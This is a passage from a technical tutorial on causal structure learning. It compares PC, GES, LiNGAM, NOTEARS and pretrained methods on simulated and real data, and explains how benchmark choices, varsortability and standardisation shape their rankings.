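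Other differences are real conflicts. If the noise were uniform and its variances unequal in the way described above, LiNGAM would return X→Y→Z and NOTEARS would return X←Y→Z. Rain raises the river in only one of these graphs. More data would not resolve the conflict, because each method would just return its own graph more consistently. The user has to decide which assumption about the noise is credible.

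### Limited data

PC and GES have the same target and both rely on faithfulness, so they should agree with unlimited data, but they may disagree with a few hundred samples. Suppose both links in the valley are weaker, with a correlation of 0.3 between X and Y and between Y and Z. The correlation between X and Z is then 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Suppose also that the correlations in 200 days of data happen to match these values exactly.

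PC commonly uses Fisher's Z test, which treats two variables as dependent if

√(n − k − 3) · ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

exceeds a threshold in absolute value. Here r is the correlation or partial correlation and k is the number of variables conditioned on. At the 1% significance level the threshold is 2.58. For X and Z the statistic is only 1.27, so PC deletes X–Z in the first round, with an empty separating set. The other two edges pass every test. PC then finds that Y is not in the separating set of X and Z, and it returns X→Y←Z, in which the flooded cellar raises the river.

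GES gets the right class from the same 200 days. The chain and the head-to-head graph have two edges each, so only fit matters. The chain's log-likelihood is higher by only 0.8, so a slightly different sample could reverse the result. PC would also have been right at a much looser significance level of 30%. It would have kept X–Z in the first round, then deleted it in the second with Y as the separating set. In a larger graph, that level would let in many false edges, so people rarely use it.

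In this example, PC missed a weak dependence between two variables that have no direct link, so it was right to delete the edge between them, but the error reversed the arrow on a different edge. Averin and colleagues describe how such errors spread as the orientation rules build on earlier arrowheads. In the original PC algorithm, even the order of the columns in the data table can change the result, because each deletion affects which tests come next. A later version, PC-stable, avoids this by updating the lists of neighbours only at the end of each round.

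### How much the settings matter

The significance level is a hyperparameter, a setting the user chooses before running a method. Machlanski, Samothrakis and Clarke (2023), in *Robustness of Algorithms for Causal Structure Learning to Hyperparameter Choice*, measured how much such settings change the results. They tested eight algorithms: PC, LiNGAM, NOTEARS, FGES (a faster version of GES), FCI (which extends PC to hidden common causes), a neural version of NOTEARS, and two methods for nonlinear equations, ANM and CAM.

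The simulated graphs had 10, 20 or 50 variables, with either one or four times as many edges as variables. Most datasets had 200 or 1,000 samples. Half the simulations used linear equations with non-Gaussian noise, and half used nonlinear equations with Gaussian noise. The researchers ran every algorithm on a grid of settings, from 8 settings for FGES to 200 for NOTEARS. They compared the best setting for each type of data, the worst setting, the default, and the single setting that did best on average across all simulations.

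Averaged over all settings and simulations, the algorithms had similar SHDs, but they differed widely on particular kinds of data. With nonlinear equations, CAM did best in all six combinations of graph size and density when every algorithm had its best setting. With the worst settings, CAM neither led nor tied for first in four of the six, and LiNGAM led or tied in all four. LiNGAM's linear model is wrong for these data, so it probably did well there because bad settings do it little harm. The rankings were steadier with linear equations. In each of those six combinations, at least one algorithm that led with the best settings also led or tied with the worst.

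FGES or PC had the best score, or tied for it, in every linear simulation, even though these simulations met LiNGAM's assumptions. Machlanski and colleagues also counted every undirected edge as an error, which penalized FGES and PC. LiNGAM's theorem guarantees the full DAG as the sample grows, but with 200 or 1,000 samples, estimating a less detailed graph more reliably produced better scores. LiNGAM improved markedly in a separate test with 50 variables and 10,000 samples.

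The worst-case results probably exaggerate the danger in practice. The grids included significance levels as high as 0.5, and an algorithm tested with 200 settings is likely to have a worse worst result than an equally robust one tested with 10. Default settings usually performed almost as well as the best ones. The choice of algorithm still mattered with ideal settings, and no algorithm came near an SHD of zero on the small sparse graphs the study examined most closely. Results on real protein measurements also depended on both the algorithm and its settings.

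They conclude that with good settings in sparse graphs, the edges an algorithm returns can be trusted but the absence of an edge cannot, since almost all the remaining errors were omissions. This is hard to apply because finding the best settings required the true graph, and a method can avoid false edges by returning few edges.

### Weak dependences and neural methods

Some of these errors might come from poor models of the equations or from searches that stopped too early. An experiment in *Since Faithfulness Fails* was designed to rule out both. The researchers generated 90 datasets from random graphs with five variables, with small random neural networks as the equations and added Gaussian noise. For each variable and each possible set of parents, they then trained a separate network to predict the variable from those parents, using the same architecture as the networks that generated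 the data. They could then use these predictions to score every possible DAG without a search.

This procedure found the right equivalence class for 6 of the 90 datasets at 80 samples, 26 at 250, 34 at 2,500 and 35 at 8,000. At 8,000 samples, the average structural Hamming distance (SHD) between the returned and true classes was just under 2, which the researchers described as almost a quarter of the edges. In effect, the scores were not a reliable way to tell whether an edge was present or absent.

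The researchers attribute this to dependences that are real but too weak to detect. They use λ-strong faithfulness, a stricter form of faithfulness that requires every dependence implied by the graph to produce a correlation or partial correlation larger than λ in absolute value. The smallest such value is 0.5 in the original valley and 0.09 in the weakened valley. For PC with linear equations, the smallest λ that can be detected shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size, so detecting a correlation half as large takes about four times as much data.

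Larger graphs have many more pairs of variables and conditioning sets, so weak dependences become common, and a single one is enough to violate λ-strong faithfulness. Among sparse random graphs with only six variables, about half the distributions were λ-strong faithful for λ = 0.03 and about 20% for λ = 0.1. The exhaustive procedure also needed more data when the estimated λ was lower. Datasets it solved with 20 samples had values around 0.2, while those that needed 8,000 were all below 0.05.

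The same paper compares four practical neural methods, DCDI, BayesDAG, DiBS and SDCD, after tuning each on the same kinds of graph. Their ranking depended strongly on graph size. DiBS had the lowest average SHD with five variables (2.6) but the highest with 30 (68.0), while DCDI had the highest with five (5.7) and the lowest with 30 (45.9). With ten variables, DiBS improved little beyond about 800 samples and DCDI little beyond 250.

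*Since Faithfulness Fails* concludes that neural causal discovery needs a different paradigm, which goes further than its evidence. In a smaller test on ten datasets, the average number of wrong graphs that scored significantly better than the true one fell from 45.5 with 800 samples to 1.3 with 8,000. More data was therefore still helping, even though the number of exact recoveries had nearly stopped rising. All the graphs were also random and all the equations were randomly initialised networks, so dependences in real systems might be stronger or weaker. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that a few thousand observational samples are often too few, even for five variables and a nearly ideal method.

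### When agreement is evidence

Researchers can try to compensate for unreliable methods by running several and trusting the arrows they share, but how much this helps depends on whether the methods make the same mistakes. Suppose a method returns an arrow 80% of the time when the arrow exists and 20% of the time when it doesn't. One positive result then multiplies the odds that the arrow exists by 4. A positive result from a second method with the same error rates multiplies the odds by 4 again if its errors are independent of the first method's, but adds no evidence if the two methods always make the same errors.

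The errors of PC, GES and NOTEARS are probably correlated. With Fisher's test and a Gaussian likelihood, PC and GES use only the sample size and the covariances between variables, and the least-squares score in NOTEARS also depends only on the covariances. A chance pattern in the covariances can therefore cause errors in all three. In the original valley, suppose 200 days of data happen to show a partial correlation of 0.19 between X and Z given Y. This is enough for PC to keep the false edge X–Z at the 1% level and for GES to add it despite the penalty. LiNGAM offers a more independent check because it also uses the shape of the noise.

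Hard datasets can also cause shared errors. In *Since Faithfulness Fails*, the average SHD of the four neural methods was higher on datasets with a smaller estimated λ (rank correlation −0.46 across 90 datasets). This suggests that the methods tend to fail on the same data, although the researchers did not measure how often different methods returned the same wrong edge.

More data would reduce both problems, but not an error that comes from a shared assumption. Suppose the rain gauge stands in a neighbouring valley, where rain has no effect on the river. A weather front H, which nobody records, brings rain to both valleys, so X = H + ε_X and Y = H + ε_Y, while Z = Y + ε_Z as before. If H and all the noise terms have variance 1, regressing Y on X gives a coefficient of ½, although the true effect is zero. X and Z are still independent given Y, so the data show the same independences as a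 chain would. Ni uses a similar example to show that such a pattern cannot justify reading the coefficients as causal effects.

All four methods assume that there are no hidden common causes (causal sufficiency), so they would all join X and Y here, and their agreement would not be evidence against a hidden common cause. FCI drops this assumption, and given the same independences, its output would allow for X causing Y, Y causing X, or something else causing both. An experiment could narrow this down. Pouring a bucket of water into the gauge would raise the recorded rainfall but not the river, which would show that the recorded rainfall does not affect the river's level.

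## How simulated data with a known graph is used to rank methods

Comparing each method's graph with the known graph of a simulation can expose an error that all the methods share, which comparing their graphs with one another cannot. The experimenter can also break one assumption on purpose, for example by leaving a common cause out of the data, and measure how much worse each method performs.

### The standard experiment

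In most comparisons, the experimenter draws a random graph, turns it into an SCM, generates samples, runs every method on them and scores the results. The experimenter then repeats this with new graphs and ranks the methods by average score. Choices made at every step can change which method ranks first.

The graph usually comes from one of two random models, both described in *Interpretable, multi-dimensional Evaluation Framework for Causal Discovery from observational i.i.d. Data* (Velev and Lessmann, 2024). An Erdős–Rényi graph joins each pair of variables with the same probability, so most variables have a similar number of edges. A scale-free graph is built one variable at a time, and new variables tend to connect to those that already have many edges, so a few become hubs. Velev and Lessmann consider scale-free graphs closer to real networks, such as social networks. A random ordering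 of the variables can then set the direction of each edge.

The next choice is how strong to make the arrows. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (Yi, He et al., 2025) uses linear data with coefficients between 0.5 and 2 in absolute value, so no direct effect is weak. *Assumption violations in causal discovery and the robustness of score matching* (Montagna, Mastakouri et al., 2023) allows coefficients as small as 0.05 in its linear data. With a single arrow and noise of variance 1, Fisher's test at the 1% level needs about 32 samples to detect a coefficient of 0.5 and about 2,660 to detect one of 0.05, if the sample correlation equals the true one. The datasets in Montagna et al. have 100 or 1,000 samples.

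Yi and colleagues also gave every noise term in their linear data the same variance, which suits NOTEARS. For nonlinear data, experimenters replace the linear coefficients with random functions, often smooth curves drawn from a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions) or small neural networks with random weights.

The tester also has to choose each method's settings. Yi and colleagues used the settings that worked best on each dataset, which requires knowing the true graph. They and Montagna and colleagues counted an undirected edge as correct if the true graph had an edge in either direction between the same two variables, whereas Machlanski and colleagues counted it as an error. If PC returns X–Y–Z for the valley, its SHD is 0 under the first rule and 2 under the second. Large graphs allow more errors than small ones, so an SHD averaged over graphs of many sizes mostly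 reflects errors on the largest ones.

### What guessing would score

To interpret a method's score, we need to know what random guessing would score. Suppose the true graph joins m of the D possible pairs of variables, and someone guesses k pairs at random. On average, km/D of the guesses are right, so the expected precision is m/D regardless of k, and the expected recall is k/D.

With ten variables there are 45 pairs. If the true graph joins 20 of them, random guesses have an expected precision of 0.44. Joining every pair gives a recall of 1 and a skeleton F1 of 0.62, so an F1 of 0.6 on this graph would show no skill. With 100 variables and 200 edges, the expected precision of a guess is 0.04, so a precision of 0.44 would be far better than chance.

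Directions halve these figures, since a coin flip orients half the correctly guessed edges correctly. For the SHD, with a reversal counted as one error, the expected score of k guessed arrows is

m + k − (3/2)(km/D)

Guessing twenty arrows at random on the ten-variable graph would give an average SHD of 26.7, while returning no arrows would give 20. In general, random guessing scores worse on average than returning an empty graph whenever fewer than two thirds of all pairs of variables are joined. A low SHD on a sparse graph may therefore only mean that a method returned few arrows.

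Yi and colleagues include a random baseline. On graphs with ten variables, the baseline's SHD averages about 27, close to what the formula gives if those graphs had 20 edges. Experimenters can also build a control that uses the data but sets the direction of arrows at random, by putting the variables in a random order and regressing each one on those before it. If a method does no better than this control, the results are not evidence that it can orient arrows.

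### Testing methods outside their assumptions

An early obstacle to such comparisons was that methods return different kinds of graph. Heinze-Deml, Maathuis and Meinshausen (2017), in *Causal Structure Learning*, compared PC, FCI, GES, LiNGAM and several other methods, including one that allows for both hidden variables and feedback loops, on linear data. They compared which variables each method identified as direct causes of a given variable, and which as direct or indirect causes, instead of comparing whole graphs. They tested the methods both when their assumptions held and when those assumptions were violated.

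Montagna and colleagues extended this approach to nonlinear equations in 2023. They ran 11 methods and a random baseline on more than 60,000 datasets. The standard case used smooth random functions with additive Gaussian noise, which suited most of the methods. Each of the other scenarios changed one thing: it added hidden common causes or measurement error, made causal effects cancel out, made each sample depend on the one before, or changed the form of the equations.

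They found that methods based on score matching made surprisingly few errors in these conditions. The "score" here is the gradient of the logarithm of the data's probability density, which score matching estimates from samples. A method called SCORE uses it to find a variable with no children. Suppose x equals f(parents) plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The log-density then contains the term −(x − f)²/2σ², whose second derivative with respect to x is −1/σ², a constant. If x also has a child w = g(x) plus noise of variance τ², the second derivative gains another term:

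[(w − g(x))·g″(x) − g′(x)²] / τ²

The extra term varies from sample to sample if g is curved, so a variable whose second derivative stays constant has no children. SCORE puts that variable last in the causal order, removes it and repeats. If g is a straight line, the extra term is constant too, and SCORE can't tell which variables have no children. Almost all the methods in the study used the same procedure to select edges after ordering the variables, so differences among the order-based methods should come mainly from the ordering step.

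Two years later, Yi and colleagues tested a different family, the differentiable (gradient-based) methods such as NOTEARS and DAGMA. They compared 12 methods under eight assumption violations, in more than 70,000 runs on over 2,400 datasets. The table gives average SHDs for three of the methods on graphs with ten variables, starting from linear equations and Gaussian noise of equal variance.

| Data | NOTEARS | PC | GES | Random |
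|---|---|---|---|---|
| No violation | 1.5 | 12.4 | 13.8 | 25.6 |
| Hidden common causes | 8.5 | 18.1 | 25.9 | 27.9 |
| Measurement error | 12.5 | 19.4 | 20.2 | 25.9 |
| Every variable rescaled to variance 1 | 18.0 | 12.4 | 13.8 | 26.7 |
| Nonlinear equations | 19.0 | 17.1 | 16.2 | 28.3 |

Yi and colleagues conclude that differentiable methods are robust to common violations other than rescaling. The first three rows support this because NOTEARS stays ahead, although measurement error multiplies its SHD by eight. The last row, for nonlinear data, is weaker support. Yi and colleagues call the linear differentiable methods competitive there, but NOTEARS scored 19.0, and an empty graph would probably have scored 20. DirectLiNGAM scored exactly 20 on all ten of these datasets, as it would have if it returned no arrows.

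The favourable starting point also explains much of the result. Yi and colleagues define a noise ratio r, the largest noise variance divided by the smallest. They cite Loh and Bühlmann's theorem that, with unlimited data, least squares finds the true DAG if r < 1 + ξ/d, where d is the number of variables and ξ is the gap in score between the true DAG and the next best. In the starting data r is 1. Deleting rows with missing values leaves r at 1, and NOTEARS barely gets worse (an SHD of 2.3). Measurement error adds more noise to variables that vary more, which raises r, and the SHD climbs to 12.5. None of the eight violations consists simply of generating the data with unequal noise variances. The study therefore shows that NOTEARS tolerates several departures from data that suit it, but not whether it works on data that are unsuitable from the outset.

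The ranking of CAM and NOTEARS-MLP on nonlinear data reversed when only the type of function changed. CAM models each variable as a sum of smooth functions of its parents, and NOTEARS-MLP is the neural version of NOTEARS. With functions drawn from a Gaussian process, CAM had the lower average SHD, 4.7 against 12.4. With small random neural networks as the equations, NOTEARS-MLP had the lower average, 8.1 against 12.4. Both simulators produce nonlinear equations with added Gaussian noise, so a paper that used only one of them could have ranked either method first, depending on which simulator it chose.

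The two studies recommend different families of methods partly because they tested different ones. Yi and colleagues left out the score-matching methods, and Montagna and colleagues included only one method that Yi and colleagues class as differentiable. Neither study shows whether SCORE or NOTEARS-MLP is more robust to, for example, hidden common causes.

### Methods trained on simulated graphs

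The methods described so far analyse each dataset from scratch. Newer methods, called amortized methods or causal-discovery foundation models, do most of their computation beforehand. Velev and Lessmann ran methods from seven families on 15,360 simulated datasets each, generated by equations for which no theorem guarantees that the graph can be recovered. Amortized methods ranked near the top, along with methods that first find a causal order.

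FoundCause (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) is a neural network with about 139 million parameters. Its developers generate simulated SCMs throughout training, each with 2 to 50 variables and 100 to 599 samples. For each data table, the network outputs a probability for every possible arrow, and training adjusts the parameters to bring these probabilities closer to the true graph. It also outputs the probability that each pair of variables has a hidden common cause. FoundCause produces a graph from a new table in seconds, without further training.

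A network like this learns patterns specific to its simulator as well as general facts about cause and effect. With a standard training loss, the ideal output for an arrow is the probability, within the simulator, that the arrow exists given the data. Suppose such a network receives data from the valley and can use only the independences, which fit the chain, the fork and the reversed chain equally well. If the simulator draws Erdős–Rényi graphs and orients them by a random ordering of the variables, the fork is twice as common as either chain. The fork arises whenever the river (Y) comes first, which happens in two of the six orderings, while each chain needs one particular ordering. The ideal network therefore gives the fork a probability of 1/2 and each chain 1/4.

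The arrow from river to rain appears in both the fork and the reversed chain, so the network gives it a probability of 3/4. That probability is correct for the simulator's graphs but wrong for the valley. If the simulator had chosen uniformly among all 25 DAGs on three variables, the network would have given 2/3 for the same data. If researchers then test the network on new Erdős–Rényi graphs, its bias toward forks will count as skill.

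Blöbaum and colleagues acknowledge that training data act as a prior, and one of their experiments suggests how much this can matter. They compared how well FoundCause and FCI, which has no training, identify pairs of variables with a hidden common cause. On 40 datasets from the training simulator, FoundCause had an F1 of 0.299 and FCI 0.197. On data based on five established benchmark networks, with some well-connected variables hidden, FoundCause fell to 0.152 while FCI scored 0.202. Since FCI did no worse on the second test, FoundCause's fall probably reflects unfamiliar data. In a third test, with randomly chosen variables hidden in 14 other datasets, both did poorly and FoundCause was slightly ahead (0.087 against 0.064).

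If the test graphs come from the same simulator as the training graphs, a good score shows only that the network has learned that simulator. This problem differs from ordinary overfitting because the test graphs are new.

### CausalArena

*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these comparisons. Its main part is 1,000 simulated SCMs, with 20 for each combination of ten graph families and five sizes (10, 20, 30, 50 and 100 variables). The families include Erdős–Rényi and scale-free graphs, chains, trees and graphs with many head-to-head arrows. The SCMs use 16 kinds of equation and 15 kinds of noise, and most mix several of each.

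Li and colleagues added 100 "semantic" SCMs about practical processes, such as how wildfire smoke enters a home and affects the people inside, and 100 "formula" SCMs built around scientific equations. Both sets are still simulated, but someone has justified each arrow in their graphs. The 18 methods include seven pretrained models and a control called RandomRegress, the random-order regression described earlier. The table shows F1 followed by SHD for eight of the methods, each given 1,000 observational samples per run.

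| Method | Synthetic | Semantic | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoundCause (pretrained) | 0.62 / 80.8 | 0.63 / 26.8 | 0.52 / 33.4 |
| TabCausal (pretrained) | 0.50 / 93.6 | 0.42 / 36.1 | 0.47 / 29.5 |
| GIES (GES extended to interventions) | 0.48 / 123.6 | 0.55 / 33.4 | 0.47 / 36.7 |
| CauScale (pretrained) | 0.41 / 85.8 | 0.25 / 50.2 | 0.21 / 65.9 |
| PC | 0.31 / 115.4 | 0.33 / 33.5 | 0.22 / 31.1 |
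| NOTEARS | 0.28 / 104.2 | 0.20 / 38.1 | 0.18 / 35.2 |
| LiNGAM | 0.21 / 109.6 | 0.20 / 38.9 | 0.24 / 34.7 |
| RandomRegress (control) | 0.28 / 218.0 | 0.25 / 93.2 | 0.20 / 108.3 |

FoundCause has the highest F1 in all three columns, but the other methods rank differently on the synthetic and semantic graphs. CauScale does well on the synthetic graphs but no better than the control on the semantic ones. GIES scores below TabCausal on the synthetic graphs and above it on the semantic ones.

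The ranking also depends on the score. On the synthetic graphs, GIES beats NOTEARS by a wide margin on F1, but NOTEARS has the lower (better) SHD. NOTEARS only matches the random-ordering control on F1, but its SHD is about half the control's, probably because the control returns many spurious arrows.

To find out which conditions suit which methods, Li and colleagues calculate an interaction score for each method and category:

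(method's F1 in the category) − (method's average F1) − (category's average F1) + (overall average F1)

A positive value means that the method did better in that category than its own average and the category's difficulty would predict. GIES scores +0.120 on graphs made of layers with arrows between them, while NOTEARS scores −0.089. Li and colleagues suggest that such graphs contain many head-to-head arrows, which help methods that test for independence or search over equivalence classes. LiNGAM does relatively well with linear equations (+0.069), which match its assumptions. The pretrained model AVICI does relatively badly with linear equations (−0.081) and relatively well with equations that change in steps (+0.100).

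Graph size can also reverse a ranking. With ten variables, TabCausal had an F1 of 0.56 and CauScale 0.35. With 100, TabCausal fell to 0.36 and CauScale rose to 0.48. Li and colleagues partly attribute this to CauScale's training, which included graphs with up to hundreds of variables. More data did not always help. On graphs with 30 variables, FoundCause improved from 0.43 with 100 samples to 0.66 with 10,000, but CauScale dropped from 0.41, near its peak, to 0.35 with 10,000.

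Li and colleagues used each pretrained model's paper and code to list which of CausalArena's categories its training had covered. FoundCause's training covered 13 of the 16 kinds of equation. Averaged over graphs, equations, noise and starting variables, coverage was 49% for FoundCause, 45% for TabCausal and 38% for CDFM. These three also had the highest F1 scores on synthetic data among the pretrained models. We would expect this if the scores partly measured similarity to the training data, although varied training could also produce a better method.

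They then compared each model's F1 on categories outside its documented training with the average for four search methods that involve no training. FoundCause was still about 60% above that average, as it was on familiar categories. TabCausal was 22% above it, only four percentage points less than on familiar categories. This is good evidence that the models have learned more than a list of simulator settings. But it is a mild test of unfamiliar data. Most of the SCMs mix several kinds of equation and noise, and each SCM counts towards every category it contains, so a dataset with one unfamiliar kind of equation may otherwise be quite familiar.

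Results on real tables were less encouraging. On 13 real tables with published graphs, FoundCause had an average F1 of 0.21, behind CDFM at 0.39 and TabCausal at 0.34. Blöbaum and colleagues had reported 0.531 for FoundCause on their own 14 real and semi-synthetic datasets, narrowly the best of the methods they tested. The two collections only partly overlap. In their test, Blöbaum and colleagues also averaged repeated runs and pruned inconsistent results for FoundCause but not for its competitors. TabCausal comes from the same four researchers as CausalArena, so each team's model did better against its rival on real data that team had chosen. This may be a coincidence, but it is a reason to want tests by people without a model of their own.

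Keeping the test data unfamiliar will be difficult. Li and colleagues have published half of their SCMs for others to check and reuse, but future models may train on them. They are holding back the other half for later tests and plan to keep adding new SCMs.

### From separate conditions to one ranking

A controlled simulation is most informative when it changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed. When Yi and colleagues rescaled their linear data, the average scores of PC and GES did not change, while the SHD of NOTEARS rose from 1.5 to 18.0. The graphs and samples were the same, so the rescaling must have caused the difference. This would be harder to establish with real data, because real datasets on different scales usually differ in other ways too.

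CausalArena covers a broader range of data, but with less of this control. It varies the graph, equations and noise together, so a low score on one kind of equation might partly reflect the graphs or noise paired with it. Its interaction scores reduce this problem by averaging over many SCMs, but they don't isolate a single cause as the rescaling experiment did.

An overall ranking also needs to know how often each condition occurs outside the simulator. Take the two kinds of nonlinear function on which CAM and NOTEARS-MLP changed places. If a share q of real systems resembled the Gaussian-process data and the rest resembled the neural-network data, the expected SHDs would be

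CAM: 4.7q + 12.4(1 − q)

NOTEARS-MLP: 12.4q + 8.1(1 − q)

CAM is the better choice if q is above about 36%, and NOTEARS-MLP if it is below. The simulations provide all four SHDs but no information about q. A benchmark that weights both kinds of data equally in effect sets q to one half. CausalArena likewise weights its ten graph families equally. This is a sensible way to cover many cases, but these weights are not estimates of how common trees or scale-free graphs are in biology or economics.

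## How simulated data gives the answer away, and the simulators built to prevent it

In tests by Yi and colleagues, rescaling the variables was enough to ruin NOTEARS's results. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) had already explained how this can happen. In an ordinary simulation, the variances of the variables tend to grow along the causal order, so sorting the variables by variance nearly recovers the graph.

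### Variance along the causal order

In the original valley, where the coefficients are 1 and the noise has variance 1, the variances of rain (X), river (Y) and cellar (Z) are 1, 2 and 3. The variance increases at each step because each effect includes variation from its cause and adds some of its own.

For an arrow A→B with coefficient w, if A and B are connected in no other way,

Var(B) = w² · Var(A) + variance from B's other causes + noise variance of B

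B therefore has a larger variance than A whenever w is above 1 in absolute value. Many simulators draw coefficients uniformly between 0.5 and 2 and give them a random sign, so two thirds of them are above 1 in absolute value. When w is smaller, the other two terms often still give B the larger variance. Reisach and colleagues calculate that if A has no parents and the noise standard deviations also range from 0.5 to 2, B has the larger variance with a probability above 0.93. The growth compounds along a path, so in a chain of ten variables with these coefficients and noise of variance 1, the expected variance of the last variable is about 358.

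They measure the pattern with varsortability, which compares the variances at the two ends of every directed path:

v = Σ s(i, j) / (number of directed paths)

The sum runs over all directed paths from a variable i to a variable j. The score s is 1 if j has the larger variance, ½ if the variances are equal and 0 if i has the larger variance. A varsortability of 1 means sorting by variance gives a correct causal order, and 0 means it gives a reversed one. The valley has three directed paths (X→Y, Y→Z and X→Y→Z), and each ends at a variable with a larger variance than the one it starts from, so its varsortability is 1.

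If we record rain in a unit half the size, its variance becomes 4. Both paths that start at rain now lead to a variable with a smaller variance, and varsortability falls to 1/3, although nothing in the valley has changed.

Herman, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation*, point out that the published code doesn't quite match this definition. The code counts multiple paths between the same two variables separately only if their lengths differ. They suggest counting each pair once, which changes the values somewhat but not the overall pattern.

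Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in the linear simulations of Reisach and colleagues. In common nonlinear simulations, the averages ranged from 0.71, for small random neural networks on one type of graph, to 0.97.

### Sorting and regressing

Sortnregress is a deliberately simple method built to find out how much this pattern could contribute to a benchmark score. It sorts the variables by increasing variance, then regresses each one on all those before it, with a penalty that sets small coefficients to zero. Each nonzero coefficient becomes an arrow. In the valley, the order is X, Y, Z. Regressing Y on X gives the arrow X→Y. Regressing Z on both X and Y gives a coefficient of 0 for X and 1 for Y, which adds only Y→Z, so the method returns the true graph.

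Reisach and colleagues compared sortnregress with PC, FGES, DirectLiNGAM, NOTEARS and GOLEM, a method related to NOTEARS that maximises a Gaussian likelihood. One version of GOLEM assumes equal noise variances and the other allows unequal ones. The graphs had 10, 30 or 50 variables, and each dataset had 1,000 samples. They ran every method on the raw data and again after standardising each variable to mean 0 and variance 1.

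On raw data, sortnregress matched NOTEARS and GOLEM. After standardisation, it did no better than the same regressions in a random order, because all the variances were equal. NOTEARS and the equal-variance version of GOLEM also performed far worse. A greedy search that used the least-squares score but added arrows one at a time got far worse too, which suggests that the score matters more here than the gradient-based optimisation that NOTEARS and GOLEM share.

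Some of the good results on raw data should have looked suspicious, because the methods came close to recovering the full DAG even when the noise was Gaussian with unequal variances. In that setting, observational data normally identify only the DAG's equivalence class. The missing information came from how the simulator drew its coefficients and noise.

Sorting by variance also works in nonlinear simulations. Reisach and colleagues generated data with functions drawn from a Gaussian process, sorted the variables by variance and drew an arrow from each variable to every later one. On sparse Erdős–Rényi graphs, the average SID was 7.7, against 27.9 for a random order. On dense scale-free graphs, the figures were 7.6 and 59.5. The SID suits this crude method because it doesn't penalise extra arrows that follow the causal order.

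The same kind of information probably affected Causality 4 Climate, a public competition at the 2019 NeurIPS conference, where ordinary regression on raw data outperformed causal-discovery algorithms. In that competition, the size of a regression coefficient helped indicate whether a causal link existed.

### How standardising changes the least-squares score

With two variables, choosing a direction by least squares is the same as sorting by variance. If ρ is the correlation between A and B, the two possible graphs have these total squared errors:

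A→B: Var(A) + (1 − ρ²) · Var(B)

B→A: Var(B) + (1 − ρ²) · Var(A)

The first is smaller exactly when A has the smaller variance. Once both variances are 1, the totals are equal.

The same thing happens with the three Markov-equivalent graphs of the valley. Standardising leaves the correlations of 0.71 and 0.82 unchanged, so the true chain has residual variances of 1, ½ and ⅓, and the other two graphs have the same three values in a different order.

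| Graph | Squared error, raw data | Squared error, standardised data |
|---|---|---|
| True chain X→Y→Z | 3 | 1.83 |
| Fork X←Y→Z | 3.5 | 1.83 |
| Reversed chain X←Y←Z | 4.17 | 1.83 |

Reisach and colleagues found that NOTEARS and GOLEM often failed to recover even the right equivalence class from standardised data. This tie would be harmless if NOTEARS still found that class, as PC and GES do.

A small example shows how least squares can go wrong in this way. Suppose the river (Y) has two independent causes, rain (X) and snowmelt (S), so that Y = X + S + ε_Y, and all three noise terms have variance 1. On raw data, the true graph X→Y←S has a squared error of 3, while a wrong graph with the arrows Y→X, Y→S and X→S has an error of 4.17. After standardisation, the true graph's error is 1 + 1 + ⅓ ≈ 2.33, but the wrong graph's is 1 + ⅔ + ½ ≈ 2.17. Least squares without a sparsity penalty, which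 is how Reisach and colleagues ran NOTEARS, would now choose a graph that joins rain and snowmelt, although they are independent.

The version of GOLEM that allows unequal noise variances showed the opposite pattern, doing badly on raw data and better after standardisation. Its likelihood gives Markov-equivalent graphs equal scores, so Reisach and colleagues looked for an explanation in the optimisation and conjectured that its first steps are important. Starting from an empty graph, the first step changes the weight of an arrow i→j in proportion to the covariance of i and j divided by the variance of j. In the valley, this ratio is ½ for the true arrow X→Y and 1 for the false arrow Y→X, so the false arrow starts with twice the weight, and the penalty on cycles may then eliminate the true one. Standardising makes the two first steps equal.

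### When variance is real information

If variances really do increase from cause to effect in some field, a method can legitimately use them. Reisach and colleagues write that such information "can and should be leveraged". However, it is hard to know when variances follow this pattern.

The case for inferring causal direction from variance is strongest when the variables share a unit and something physical fixes the coefficients. Suppose two gauges on one river measure flow in cubic metres per second, and independent tributaries join between them. Almost all the water that passes the upper gauge also passes the lower one, so the coefficient is close to 1. The tributaries add variation, so the lower gauge should have the larger variance, and a method that used this to infer direction would be relying on a real property of rivers.

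Measuring a cause and its effect in the same unit does not guarantee that the effect varies more than the cause. Reisach and colleagues give the example of a darts player whose distance from the board affects how far each dart lands from its target. Both distances are in centimetres, but the misses may vary much less than the player's position. The same could happen in the valley. If the water in the cellar rose by only half a centimetre for each centimetre the river rose, with the noise as before, the variance of the cellar level would be ¼ · 2 + 1 = 1.5, which is less than the river's 2.

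Herman and colleagues go further and call varsortability nonphysical, since a physical system doesn't depend on the units used to measure it. This is a good reason not to build varsortability into a general benchmark, where the variables don't represent anything in particular. It is a weaker objection to using variance in the river example, where the common unit comes from the conservation of water. A researcher who uses variance this way has to justify it from knowledge of the system, even if the method succeeds in a simulation.

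### A pattern that survives standardisation

Standardising the data was an easy remedy, and many later benchmarks used it. But standardising doesn't change the correlations, which also contain some information about the causal order.

In the valley, the correlation rises from 0.71 between rain and river to 0.82 between river and cellar. The river has more variance to pass on than the rain, while the noise added at each step stays the same size, so the correlation between each variable and its parent grows along the chain. Reisach and colleagues used this to guess the direction of simulated chains, choosing the one in which correlations tended to increase. A method that relies on independences alone would be right half the time. The table shows how often the correlation rule was right on standardised data.

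| Size of coefficients | 3 variables | 5 variables | 10 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 2 | 73% | 87% | 97% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 62% | 69% | 71% |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 56% | 57% | 56% |

Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues (2024) proved a related result in *Standardizing Structural Causal Models*. Suppose a linear model has equal noise variances, coefficients that are all above 1 in absolute value, and a graph with no loops even when arrow directions are ignored. Then someone who knows these facts can orient all but at most one edge in each part of the graph that the equivalence class leaves undirected, even from standardised data.

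The reasoning also works for the valley, where the coefficients are exactly 1. With unit noise and coefficients of at least 1, correlations must increase along a chain. This rules out the reversed chain, from cellar to river to rain, because river and rain are less correlated than cellar and river. The fork remains possible, with coefficients of 1 from river to rain and 1.41 from river to cellar. Both remaining graphs contain the edge from river to cellar (Y→Z), so we can orient one of the two edges by knowing how the simulator drew its coefficients.

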